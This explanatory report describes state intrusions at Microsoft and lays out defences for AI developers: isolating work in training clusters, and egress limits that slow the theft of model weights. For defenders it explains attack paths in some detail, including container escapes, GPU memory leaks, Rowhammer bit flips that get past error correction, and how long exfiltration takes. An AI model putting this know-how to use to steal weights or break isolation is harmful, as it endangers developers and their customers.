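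When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a *token*, which their browser sends with later requests. The service signs the token with a secret key, and other systems check the signature. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any user without that user's password or hardware security key.

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts. The Board found that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The thefts came shortly before the US secretary of state visited Beijing. Google has linked the group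 to Operation Aurora.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until a replacement in 2021 led to a major cloud outage, after which Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic warning when a key became too old. Its system for business accounts already replaced keys automatically, but Microsoft had not extended this to consumer accounts.

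The stolen key should still have worked only on consumer mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one common list, at customers' request. It didn't adequately update the code that programs used to tell the two apart, so business email accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The system also didn't check tokens against a record of those Microsoft had issued. Together these mistakes gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

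The State Department noticed the breach first because its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and couldn't examine the earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected that log for the department.

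Microsoft took ten days after the State Department's call to realise that attackers were forging tokens. It had revoked the key by the end of June, and the attackers almost immediately started phishing for access to the same mailboxes.

#### How the key got out

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a *crash dump*, the kind of memory copy that Google turns off. It then found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

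An intrusion in 2021 may have led to the theft of the key. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a small networking company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials to use on that device, and the group used them to enter Microsoft's network and look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the theft, and it lacked the logs to settle the question.

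The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Its best evidence is what Microsoft's competitors were already doing. Google recorded as many credentials as possible when it issued them, so it could reject forgeries. Amazon's system signed each request with a signature that authorised only that action. Oracle gave each customer its own pair of keys.

The Board is right that automatic replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, but replacement might not have kept the group out. Nobody knows how the group stole the key, and if it still had the access it used, it could have stolen the next one too. Checking each token against a record of issued tokens would have helped whether the stolen key was old or new.

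### Midnight Blizzard: an old test account

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group of SVR hackers. Their 2023 intrusion began in a *tenant* (a separate area of Microsoft's cloud) that Microsoft had set up for testing and no longer needed. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the hackers used *password spraying*, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid being blocked (Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024)). They guessed the password of one account that had no multifactor login.

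From there the hackers reached executives' email in three steps:

1. They found an old test application that had its own permissions, including elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
2. They created more applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
3. They used the old application to give the new ones a role that could read corporate mailboxes.

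The Midnight Blizzard hackers never needed to log in as a Microsoft executive, so strong login checks on executives' laptops would not have stopped them. At first they searched for what Microsoft knew about their group.

"This is nutty," Schneier (2024) wrote in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asking why a test account could reach executives' email and why it had no two-factor login. On the second point, Microsoft explained that its current rules would require multifactor login if a team set up the same tenant today, but such rules do little good if nobody applies them to existing systems. The application's access to corporate email was the more serious mistake, because without it a guessed password would have exposed only a test environment.

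Microsoft discovered the intrusion in its own email logs. In January 2024 it said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, but in March Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. CSIAC's *ED 24-02*, a summary of a US emergency directive, reports that the email also contained secrets customers had shared with Microsoft, and that the hackers tried to use them to enter customers' systems. In February the hackers increased their password spraying as much as tenfold. An AI developer should therefore keep credentials out of email and chat, and replace any that an intruder may have read there.

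Microsoft said that no vulnerability in its products had caused the attack. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who then worked for Microsoft's rival SentinelOne, disagreed, arguing, according to The Stack, that hackers had used the same flaws in Microsoft's identity service against other companies. The dispute is partly about what counts as a flaw. The service did what its permissions allowed, but it let one forgotten application grant access to the company's mailboxes.

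### What Microsoft has changed

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the *Secure Future Initiative*, a company-wide effort to improve its security. By April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Robert Joyce, who served on the Review Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he saw "significant effort" to get rid of outdated technology.

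Microsoft started with its signing keys, which it began to generate, store and automatically replace in *hardware security modules*, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. These are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. By April 2025, all its token-signing keys for consumer and business accounts were in such modules or in virtual machines with encrypted memory, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft also uses a standard code library to check more than 94% of its business identity tokens. The rest still matter because the Storm-0558 attack depended on a mistake in how programs checked tokens.

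Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures, from July 2026. Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications, and phishing-resistant login covers 99.97% of its combinations of user and device. It puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. Roughly, this isolation keeps an intruder from using a credential found in one environment to cross into another, as Midnight Blizzard did.

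Microsoft's progress on logs and suppliers is less complete. Its policy is to keep security logs for two years, but in November 2025 only about 72% of its services fully complied with its standard log format. In July 2026, its default settings stopped 83% of software pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources. A similar-sounding figure was about 89% in November 2025, but the two probably measure different things, so progress is hard to judge from outside.

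Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. If the initiative still has the 28 objectives it had in 2025, ten are in none of these groups. The percentages also don't show how much access an intruder could get through the remaining gaps. One credential among the last 1.3% might open only an empty test system, or it might give an intruder the kind of access that the old test application did.

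The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* criticizes Microsoft for never halting development of its main platforms, as it did for a security campaign in 2002. The comparison is a fair measure of Microsoft's priorities, though halting all development would also have delayed work unrelated to these weaknesses.

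### Would ordinary discipline have stopped them?

One reading of these cases is that the companies neglected basic precautions. Midnight Blizzard supports this best, because an intelligence service capable of more advanced attacks got in by guessing a password, and a second login factor on that account would have stopped it. Storm-0558 supports it nearly as well, because Microsoft's competitors had working controls that would have blocked or exposed the forged tokens. SolarWinds is less clear, because prompt patching would not have kept the SVR out if it got in with a zero-day. Stronger protection of the build system might still have limited what it could do next.

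A second reading is that a very large company cannot maintain this discipline everywhere. Microsoft had at least 1.4 million applications that it didn't need, and any of them with broad permissions could have given an intruder a way in. Basic precautions can also disrupt service. Microsoft stopped replacing keys because doing so had caused an outage, which customers notice at once, while an old key goes unnoticed until someone steals it. Midnight Blizzard's password spraying began within weeks of the Secure Future Initiative's announcement, and Microsoft still has gaps after more than two years of work. Google also still has exceptions to its own controls.

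The first reading is more convincing for signing keys and build systems. A company has few enough to list them all, and competitors of similar size protected theirs. The second is more convincing for old accounts, which a large company creates faster than it can reliably track. A large company should therefore aim for near-perfect discipline with its signing keys and build systems. Elsewhere, it should assume it has missed something and make sure a forgotten account gives access to very little.

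Even perfect discipline would not have ended these operations. Storm-0558 turned to phishing when it lost its key, and Midnight Blizzard intensified its password guessing after Microsoft discovered it. But hardware security keys work against both methods, so closing the easy routes still makes intrusion harder for a state. The public record overrepresents intrusions that someone caught. States may have carried out others with methods that ordinary precautions don't affect.

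### What AI developers can do

#### Find old and test environments

An AI developer is much smaller than Microsoft, but its researchers constantly create accounts, storage areas and small clusters for experiments. Recording these at creation is easier than searching for them years later. Microsoft now adds about 80% of its software repositories and pipelines to its inventory when they are created and the rest within 24 hours. A developer could also give every test environment a named owner and an expiry date, and shut it down on that date unless the owner renews it.

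Besides listing its environments, the developer should check which test accounts and applications have permissions outside their own environment, because the danger comes from connections between environments. Microsoft could have listed its test tenant and still missed the application that connected that tenant to corporate email. The developer should forbid any permissions that give test accounts or applications access to frontier weights. When researchers want real weights for a realistic test, they can run the test in the protected environment instead of connecting the test environment to the protected one.

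The same caution applies when a developer buys a start-up. The Affirmed engineer's device became dangerous to Microsoft when Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials. Issuing new laptops to everyone who joins through an acquisition costs little compared with the loss of a model.

#### Keep signing keys in hardware and replace them

A developer's most important keys include those that give training jobs their identities, sign approved software and decrypt checkpoints. If these keys stay in hardware security modules, an intruder can't copy them and use them later from elsewhere. An intruder who takes over the software that requests signatures can still request signatures, so the module should log every one. The developer can then compare this log with the credentials its systems receive and identify as forgeries any that have a valid signature but no entry in the log.

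The Review Board suggests replacing keys automatically, for instance every month. A training run can last longer than that, and a key change that interrupts thousands of accelerators would be expensive. A developer that has never practised the change will be tempted to postpone it, as Microsoft did after its outage. Developers should test key replacement on a small job before a long run begins, and set an alarm for any key that is overdue for replacement. Using a separate key for each project would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen one.

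#### Keep logs long enough

Microsoft dated the start of Storm-0558's intrusion to 15 May 2023, but it normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. The SolarWinds attackers were inside for almost two years. GAO found that federal agencies preserved data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect about these attacks. The Board recommends that cloud providers keep access logs for a signing key as long as they use the key and for at least two years afterwards, and it suggests ten years or more for some logs.

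An AI developer should keep records for at least as long, showing who read each checkpoint and who changed training code. It may discover that a checkpoint was stolen only when a similar model appears elsewhere, or that one was sabotaged only after building other models on it. The developer should store these records where the cluster's own administrators can't alter them, and someone has to review them. The State Department detected Storm-0558 because its staff had spent three years learning what normal mailbox access looked like and then followed up an ambiguous alert.

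#### Treat suppliers as part of the attack surface

Attackers still often get in through suppliers. In October 2026 attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many AI models. They stole credentials for its code repository and published a malicious version that stole users' credentials and installed a backdoor (The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026)). The report doesn't attribute the attack to a state, but a state could do the same, and AI developers are obvious targets among the tool's users.

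States also attack through suppliers. The same month, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a group that used AI agents to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. The group then abused applications' credentials in Microsoft 365, combining the supplier route of SolarWinds with a method like Midnight Blizzard's. In November, hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard hijacked a website analytics script to attack iPhones and Android phones, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). An AI developer has no contract with most suppliers of such scripts, so it can't audit them.

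Audits are difficult even where a contract exists. In 2020 GAO reported that none of the 23 federal agencies it reviewed had fully adopted the recommended practices for supplier risk. It is more dependable to assume that any supplier's next update could be malicious and to limit what that update could do. A developer can require that outside packages be installed only from an internal copy it has checked, and can build its most sensitive programs in more than one environment. Emergency security patches need a faster route, since known flaws stay open while the patches are being checked.

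Inside a training cluster, the scheduler and the monitoring system need particular attention because, like Orion, they connect to nearly every host. The monitoring system collects measurements and doesn't need permission to start jobs or read checkpoints. The scheduler has to be able to start jobs, which is another reason for the storage service to make its own identity checks.

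## Separating teams and jobs inside a training cluster

Builders want a training cluster to behave like one enormous computer. *Isolation* works against this by dividing the cluster so that an intruder in one part can't read or change the rest. A developer has to decide where to divide it and how much speed and convenience to give up.

### Four different separations

People use the word "isolation" for four separations that deal with different dangers, and a cluster can have one while lacking the others.

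Cloud providers separate their customers from one another. Almost anyone can become a customer, so a provider has to assume that some are hostile and will run any code they choose. An AI developer relies on this separation when it rents machines, and has to provide it when it runs customers' code, for example to adapt a model to their data.

Separating *teams* within a company protects against stolen accounts and employees recruited by an attacker. The company has vetted its employees to some degree, but either threat can look like someone doing their job. Team boundaries also support need-to-know rules, which limit what people learn as well as what their accounts can open.

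Separating *trusted from untrusted jobs* depends on the code they run, not on who starts them. Google counts a job as trusted if it can trace the program and its settings to reviewed code and the job doesn't process arbitrary outside data. By that standard, loyal researchers start untrusted jobs every day when they try a downloaded package or let an AI agent run code it has just written.

Developers also separate *research systems from production systems*, which serve customers. Production systems take requests from the internet and hold customers' data, but their code changes slowly. Research systems hold the newest models, and their code may change hourly. Production systems need little from research except finished models, so a single controlled transfer can replace most connections between them.

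A company that rents entire machines is well separated from the provider's other customers, but it may still let every employee read every checkpoint. The provider's assurances about isolation don't cover access within the company.

### Containers, virtual machines and whole machines

A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the host machine. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, so most clusters run their jobs in them. But all the containers on a host share one *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in any privileged software that serves the containers, can let a program escape its container and take control of the host.

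Accelerators make this worse, because a container has to reach them through privileged software on the host, which on Nvidia hardware is the Nvidia Container Toolkit. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another flaw, which the company found in 2025. A helper program with full privileges on the host accepted settings from the container, so whoever built the container could gain *root* access, or complete administrative control. On a host that several customers shared, the intruder could then have read or altered all their data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 and published a security bulletin in July 2025, two months after receiving the report.

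Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that shared systems need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. Google agrees that containers are weaker than virtual machines, but still runs most of its own jobs in containers because it considers the trade-off worthwhile for trusted jobs. These positions are compatible because Wiz studies services that run strangers' code, whereas Google is describing code it has reviewed. An AI developer's research cluster is more like the services Wiz studies than its managers may assume, because so much of its code is new, downloaded or written by a model.

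A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called the *hypervisor* keeps the virtual machines on a host apart. If a container runs inside a virtual machine, an intruder who breaks out of the container controls only that virtual machine and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. Hypervisors have flaws, but they expose far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does.

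If a job has a whole machine to itself, no other job runs alongside it. Large training jobs usually take whole machines anyway, for speed, so separating them this way takes almost no extra resources while they run. The separation is weaker between one job and the next on the same machine, because an intruder with root access may have altered the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware, and such changes can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. When Google moves a machine from one isolated pool to another, it removes all the jobs, restarts the machine and runs its most thorough cleaning process to check the firmware.

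None of these measures separates machines from one another. A job that has a host to itself can still send traffic across the network and open files on the shared storage.

### Ethernet segments and InfiniBand partition keys

Most clusters use Ethernet, the usual technology for office networks, for management and often for storage. An operator can divide one physical Ethernet network into virtual segments. The switches label each piece of traffic with its segment and deliver it only there, so machines in different segments can communicate only through a router or firewall that applies rules. Because segments separate machines, two teams' jobs running on the same host may well share a segment.

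Kubernetes, an open-source control plane that many companies use, can restrict which individual jobs may communicate. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide for customers who rent its version of Kubernetes, recommends blocking all traffic between jobs, between teams' areas and to the internet, then allowing only what particular applications need. Software on the host often enforces these rules, so an intruder who has taken over the host can disable them, while rules in the network switches stay in force.

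Many clusters connect their accelerators with InfiniBand, a fast network technology from scientific supercomputing. InfiniBand divides the network by giving each message a 16-bit *partition key*. The receiving network adapter discards any message whose key doesn't match one of its own. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks a machine as a full or limited member. Two limited members of a partition can't communicate with each other, so an operator can let every team reach a shared storage server, but not one another, by making the server a full member and the teams' hosts limited members.

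Despite the name, a partition key is a label rather than a secret. It doesn't encrypt anything, and a machine that can read the traffic can also read the key. The protection depends on the *subnet manager*, the program that assigns partition keys to each adapter. An intruder who controls that program can put any host into any partition. Operators should have the switches check partition keys too, in case an intruder tampers with an adapter, and set the separate management key that stops other machines from reconfiguring the network.

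InfiniBand also lets one host read and write another's memory, if the second host has allowed it, without involving the second host's operating system. This accounts for much of InfiniBand's speed, but it also means that a firewall running on the host can't inspect the traffic. If a developer restricts its Ethernet network but leaves InfiniBand as a single partition, the network that carries the model remains open to every host on it.

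### Sharing an accelerator

Large training jobs don't share accelerators (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs), but small experiments, interactive work and models that serve few users often do. In *time-slicing*, jobs take turns on a chip, and their data can stay in its memory between turns. Some schedulers give each job a quarter of a second per turn by default. Nvidia's *Multi-Instance GPU*, or MIG, instead divides a chip into fixed parts, each with its own section of memory. Researchers have broken the separation between time-sliced jobs by reading data another job left behind and by corrupting data another job had stored.

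#### Reading leftovers

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a leak the security company found in AMD, Apple and Qualcomm accelerators. The affected chips didn't clear their local memory, a small, fast working area, between programs. A second program could therefore read what the first had left there, even from inside another container. On a large AMD card running a 7-billion-parameter language model, about 181 MB leaked per question, and the researchers used this data to reconstruct the model's answers to another user.

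The leak was less dangerous to the weights. The researchers recovered about 80 MB of them per calculation, under 2% of the model. That was enough to identify which public model the victim was running, so they could download the rest. An attacker couldn't do this with an unpublished model, so its developer would have more to fear for its prompts and results than for its weights.

The remedy is to clear the memory between programs. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, expected this to require cooperation from hardware makers, software libraries and programmers. SecurityWeek reported that AMD planned its fix for March 2024 but did not intend to enable it by default. Nvidia confirmed to Trail of Bits that the leak didn't affect its devices, possibly because earlier research had exposed similar leaks in them. Developers that mix brands of accelerator should test each one,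 since the test only requires one program to write a known value and another to look for it.

#### Damaging a neighbour's memory

Computer memory stores bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in the rows beside it and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, a weakness called *Rowhammer*. Security researchers had known about it in ordinary computers for a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia accelerator, the A6000 workstation card.

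The researchers managed only eight bit flips across four sections of memory, but a single flip could ruin a model. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, and the victim ran one of five image-recognition models. The attack cut the models' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less. It did so by flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which normally multiplies the weight by 65,536. Two of the four flips that the researchers tried on the models hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

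This is a crude form of sabotage, because a developer would notice that the model had stopped working and reload a clean copy. The tests also used running models rather than training jobs, and these were older image models that are tiny by current standards.

Lin and colleagues point out that MIG blocks this attack between customers because it keeps their data in separate sections of memory. *Error-correcting memory*, which stores extra bits to detect and repair damage, also stopped the attack. On the A6000, error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia recommended it as the main defence.

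The Hacker News (2026) reported three newer attacks in April that used flipped bits to gain higher privileges, and in some cases full control of the host. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated Nvidia's error correction. It produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. At those rates, several flips sometimes land in the same small block. The error correction repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but it can treat three as one and change the block to a different wrong value.

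With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until the card was reset, and the researchers estimate that a node under attack would lose 22.7% of its working time. After about four days of preparation, they also gained root access to the host from an ordinary account in under two minutes.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card in the root attack. Allocating whole cards to teams therefore protects each team's data on the card but doesn't contain an attacker who breaks out to the host. Containing that attacker requires keeping everyone else's jobs off the host and giving the host no access to other teams' files.

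The attack hasn't worked on the hardware that matters most for frontier training. All four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, while the large server accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The researchers found no flips on the HBM cards they tested. Nvidia also saw none on HBM2e cards, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The server cards use the same class of error correction, so triple flips would get past it, but no one has yet published a way to cause them on those cards. It would be unwise to count on that lasting, because it took only about a year to get from eight flips to defeating the main defence.

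For now, developers can restrict untrusted code on workstation cards to hosts that hold nothing valuable. They can also monitor the cards' error counts, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack. This monitoring is imperfect because the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a bit flip that gets past error correction doesn't trigger the repair process that operators would otherwise notice. Only the manufacturers can provide lasting fixes, such as memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

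### Storage permissions and job identities

Researchers on separate hosts usually still share a file system, so the separation between teams depends largely on storage permissions. In older, simpler shared file systems, the host sends the user's identity with each request, and the storage server accepts it without verification. An intruder with root access to one host can impersonate any user and read that user's files. These permissions protect against honest mistakes and curious colleagues, but they fail once someone breaks out of a container.

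A safer design, like BeyondProd's, ties access to the identity of the job. A researcher who works on two projects can then run a job for one that can't read the other's checkpoints. If permissions were based on the user's name, that job could read both projects' checkpoints. Google Cloud recommends giving jobs short-lived credentials instead of permanent ones, and encrypting each tenant's stored data with a different key. An intruder who copies the disks then still needs a key for each project to read its data.

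Someone with root access to a host can usually read the credentials of every job running on it, so these credentials don't protect the jobs from that person. For untrusted jobs, a developer can keep the credential outside the job's environment and have a separate program make the approved requests. Anthropic says of its AI agents that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) if the credential was never in it.

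Programs that copy or process everyone's files undo much of this separation. If one scheduled job, like K2-Horizon's, copied the finished checkpoints of five projects to outside storage, its credential would give access to all five sets. Backup systems, search indexes and clean-up scripts have the same problem, and a developer that lists only its human users will miss these programs.

### The scheduler and the control plane

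Every layer described so far depends on settings from the cluster's control plane. The scheduler decides which jobs share a host, and other parts of the control plane issue the jobs' identities and network rules. An intruder who controls these systems can remove the boundaries by changing the settings, without having to break through them.

Kubernetes divides a cluster into *namespaces*, areas with separate names and permissions. If permissions are set well, a researcher in one namespace can't list, stop or alter jobs in another. But a namespace is only a record in the control plane and doesn't isolate running programs. Two jobs in different namespaces may run on the same host, separated only by their containers.

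Wiz's *SAPwned* shows how such a system can fail. SAP, a German software company, offers a service called AI Core on which customers train and run models. Wiz's researchers signed up as an ordinary customer and ran their own code, as the service allows. A network filter was supposed to block that code from reaching SAP's internal systems, but it ran alongside the customer's job, and the researchers found a way around it.

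Several internal services behind the filter accepted requests from anyone who could reach them. Six file stores held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer. A service for installing software let the researchers start a job with full administrative rights over the cluster. They could then have read or altered other customers' models and taken customers' stored passwords for Amazon and other providers. Wiz reports that no customer lost any data.

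The researchers never had to break out of a container onto its host. Wiz judges that the same break-in would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required authentication, which supports the case for zero trust. SAP released a first fix in February 2024, three weeks after Wiz reported the flaws, but it was incomplete. Wiz got around it twelve days later using two new flaws, and SAP finished fixing them all in May.

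A research cluster at an AI developer has similar shared services for packages, logs, experiment results and much else. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), isolation failed in an OpenAI research environment in July 2026, and the company has since built controls for its higher-risk and untrusted jobs. These controls are meant to ensure that no single compromise can open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

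A developer can check a design against a rule like that on paper. For each shared service, the reviewer assumes an intruder controls it completely, then lists the jobs it can start, the files it can read and the networks it can reach. A package service normally needs access to the internet to fetch new software and to every team's hosts to deliver it, so it fails the check unless the developer splits those two functions. One part can fetch and inspect packages, and another, with no internet access, can distribute them.

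Sometimes it is better to remove a shared service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a security campaign that began in April, the company retired shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating.

### Google's workload security rings

Google controls which jobs may share a machine, rather than trying to make every boundary on it strong enough to separate any two jobs. It sorts jobs into four classes, called *workload security rings*, with rules about which classes may run together. The aim is that an intruder who breaks out of one job finds only jobs of similar sensitivity on the same machine. The rings also help against *side-channel* attacks, in which a program infers another program's secrets from small effects on the hardware they share, such as changes in timing.

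| Class | What belongs in it | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | A few services on which the whole company's security depends, such as identity management | Foundational machines only |
| Sensitive | Jobs that could cause widespread outages or can read customers' data | Production machines only |
| Hardened | Less critical supporting jobs that run reviewed code or run in a sandbox | Production machines by preference, or development machines |
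| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines only |

Google keeps the three kinds of machine in separate pools, including several foundational and production pools, and removes the routes by which an intruder could move from one pool to another. It classes a job as hardened based on the controls on it, regardless of its purpose, because here Google is concerned about the harm the job might do to its neighbours.

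Hardened jobs make the arrangement affordable. Demand in each pool rises and falls, so strict separation would leave many machines idle. Hardened jobs can run in either of the two larger pools, so they use the machines that sensitive and unhardened jobs leave free. Google accepts that an unhardened job might take over a hardened one on a development machine. To limit the consequences, it doesn't let hardened jobs create new jobs, so an intruder can't use one to start a job on a production machine.

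An AI developer could sort most of its work this way. The scheduler, identity system and key store would be foundational. The main training run and checkpoint storage would be sensitive, routine data preparation would be hardened, and small experiments would be unhardened.

Google's rules don't provide a machine for a job that is both sensitive and unhardened. An experiment that runs new, unreviewed code on the newest model is both, because of the data it uses and the code it runs. Such experiments are a large part of a frontier laboratory's work. Running them on production machines would put untrusted code beside the main training run, while running them on development machines would put the newest model beside everything else that runs there.

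One solution is to give each project a separate pool of machines for its experiments on valuable models. Each job gets whole hosts, and it has no internet access and no credentials that work outside the pool. An intruder in one of these jobs could still read the weights that the job uses. To prevent that, a developer needs a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network where only a few reviewed programs can read the weights. Experiments then have to send their requests to those programs.

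### Five projects and ten administrators

To see how much separating teams achieves, suppose a developer has 500 staff and five projects. Ten are platform administrators, who keep the cluster running, and the other 490 are researchers, 98 to a project. With *flat* access, any account can open all five projects. The developer then restricts each researcher to one project.

| | Flat access | One project each |
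|---|---|---|
| Projects that a stolen researcher account opens | 5 | 1 |
| Accounts that open any given project | 500 | 108 |
| Accounts that open all five projects | 500 | 10 |

A stolen researcher account now gives access to one fifth of what it used to. That helps a lot against an intruder who steals whatever account they can. But a state that wants the newest model will choose its targets, and 108 accounts can still reach that project, belonging to 98 researchers and ten administrators. To reach all five projects, the state would need either one administrator's account or a researcher's account from each project, which would take five well-chosen thefts or an average of about eleven random ones.

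Dividing the cluster into ten projects instead of five would halve what a researcher's account can open, but administrators could still open everything. If the scheduler, backup job, software installer and storage manager can also reach every project, then fourteen identities can open everything, and four of them are programs that run day and night and can't use a physical security key. Because each of these identities can reach all five projects in this example, the projects effectively share one security boundary.

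One way the developer can shrink that group is to give administrators full access only for the day they need it and with a colleague's approval, as Google does. If each administrator needs it one day in twenty, someone who steals an administrator's account on a random day will usually gain no special access.

The lab can also split the shared services. If each of the five projects had its own scheduler, storage system and two administrators, nobody could open everything, but two people can't cover nights, illness and holidays. A cheaper compromise is to give only the project with the most valuable model its own scheduler, storage and three of the ten administrators, while the other four projects keep sharing. This only reduces the number of accounts that can open the valuable project from 108 to 101, but the seven removed belong to administrators and were among the most dangerous, because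 an administrator can also alter logs and give other people access. An attacker who took over the cluster shared by the other four projects would then have to break into the fifth separately.

The 98 researchers are now the larger part of the problem. Many of them probably don't need to copy the model's files to run experiments on it, so the developer can remove the permissions they don't use. It also has to update permissions when researchers change projects. If they keep their old ones each time, the developer will gradually return to flat access.

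### What separation costs

The most visible drawback of separation is idle accelerators. Suppose each of the five projects needs 1,600 accelerators on average, with a standard deviation of 400, and the developer buys enough to cover the average plus two standard deviations. Five separate pools require 5 × (1,600 + 2 × 400) = 12,000 accelerators. In a single pool, a busy project can often use accelerators that a quieter one doesn't need. If the projects' needs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 400 × √5, or about 894, so the shared pool requires 8,000 + 2 × 894, or about 9,800. Separation therefore requires about 2,200 extra accelerators, which are idle most of the time.

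That is a high estimate for many developers. If all the projects get busy at once, such as before a release, the shared pool needs nearly 12,000 as well, and separation requires almost no extra capacity. A long training run also needs a steady number of machines, so it has little spare capacity for other projects to use. The extra capacity is needed mainly for small experiments, whose needs change from day to day. It therefore makes sense to give the main training run its own machines and let experiments of similar sensitivity share a pool.

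Moving machines between pools recovers some of the idle time, but each move requires removing jobs and doing the cleaning that Google describes, so a developer might reasonably do it weekly but not hourly. Google says sandboxes can also reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the job. That loss is tolerable for a small experiment but very expensive for a training run on thousands of accelerators.

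Isolation also slows research, an effect that is harder to measure and may be larger. Researchers lose time waiting for permissions, and teams repeat work because they can't see that others have done it. Faults take longer to diagnose when no one can see the whole system, as the operators of the Solar Open cluster found. A developer can speed up diagnosis by sharing measurements such as temperatures, error counts and network speeds across teams while keeping code and checkpoints separate.

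Building the boundaries also takes skilled people away from other work. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its 2026 campaign, and its product teams paused most new features. In October Anthropic reported a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". Prototypes like this are a sensible way to find out how much separation hinders researchers before imposing it on all of them. They could show, for example, how often researchers give up on experiments that need someone else's approval, which can't be calculated from idle machine time.

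## Keeping the weights in: enclaves and limits on outgoing data

If an intruder takes over a job that has to read the weights, the developer can still try to stop the intruder from sending them out. An *egress limit* caps how fast data can leave a protected environment, so that sending out a whole model takes long enough for someone to notice.

The cap on outgoing data works for weights because they are so large, while most of what people need from a model is text, which takes up far less data. A folder of stolen emails or source code can leave over almost any connection in minutes, and a cap tight enough to prevent that would also stop the company's normal work.

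### How long a theft takes

The shortest possible time for sending a file out is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes). At 10 gigabits per second, the thief needs 8 × 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, to copy it out. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed to 4 bits per weight, 0.5 TB |
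|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

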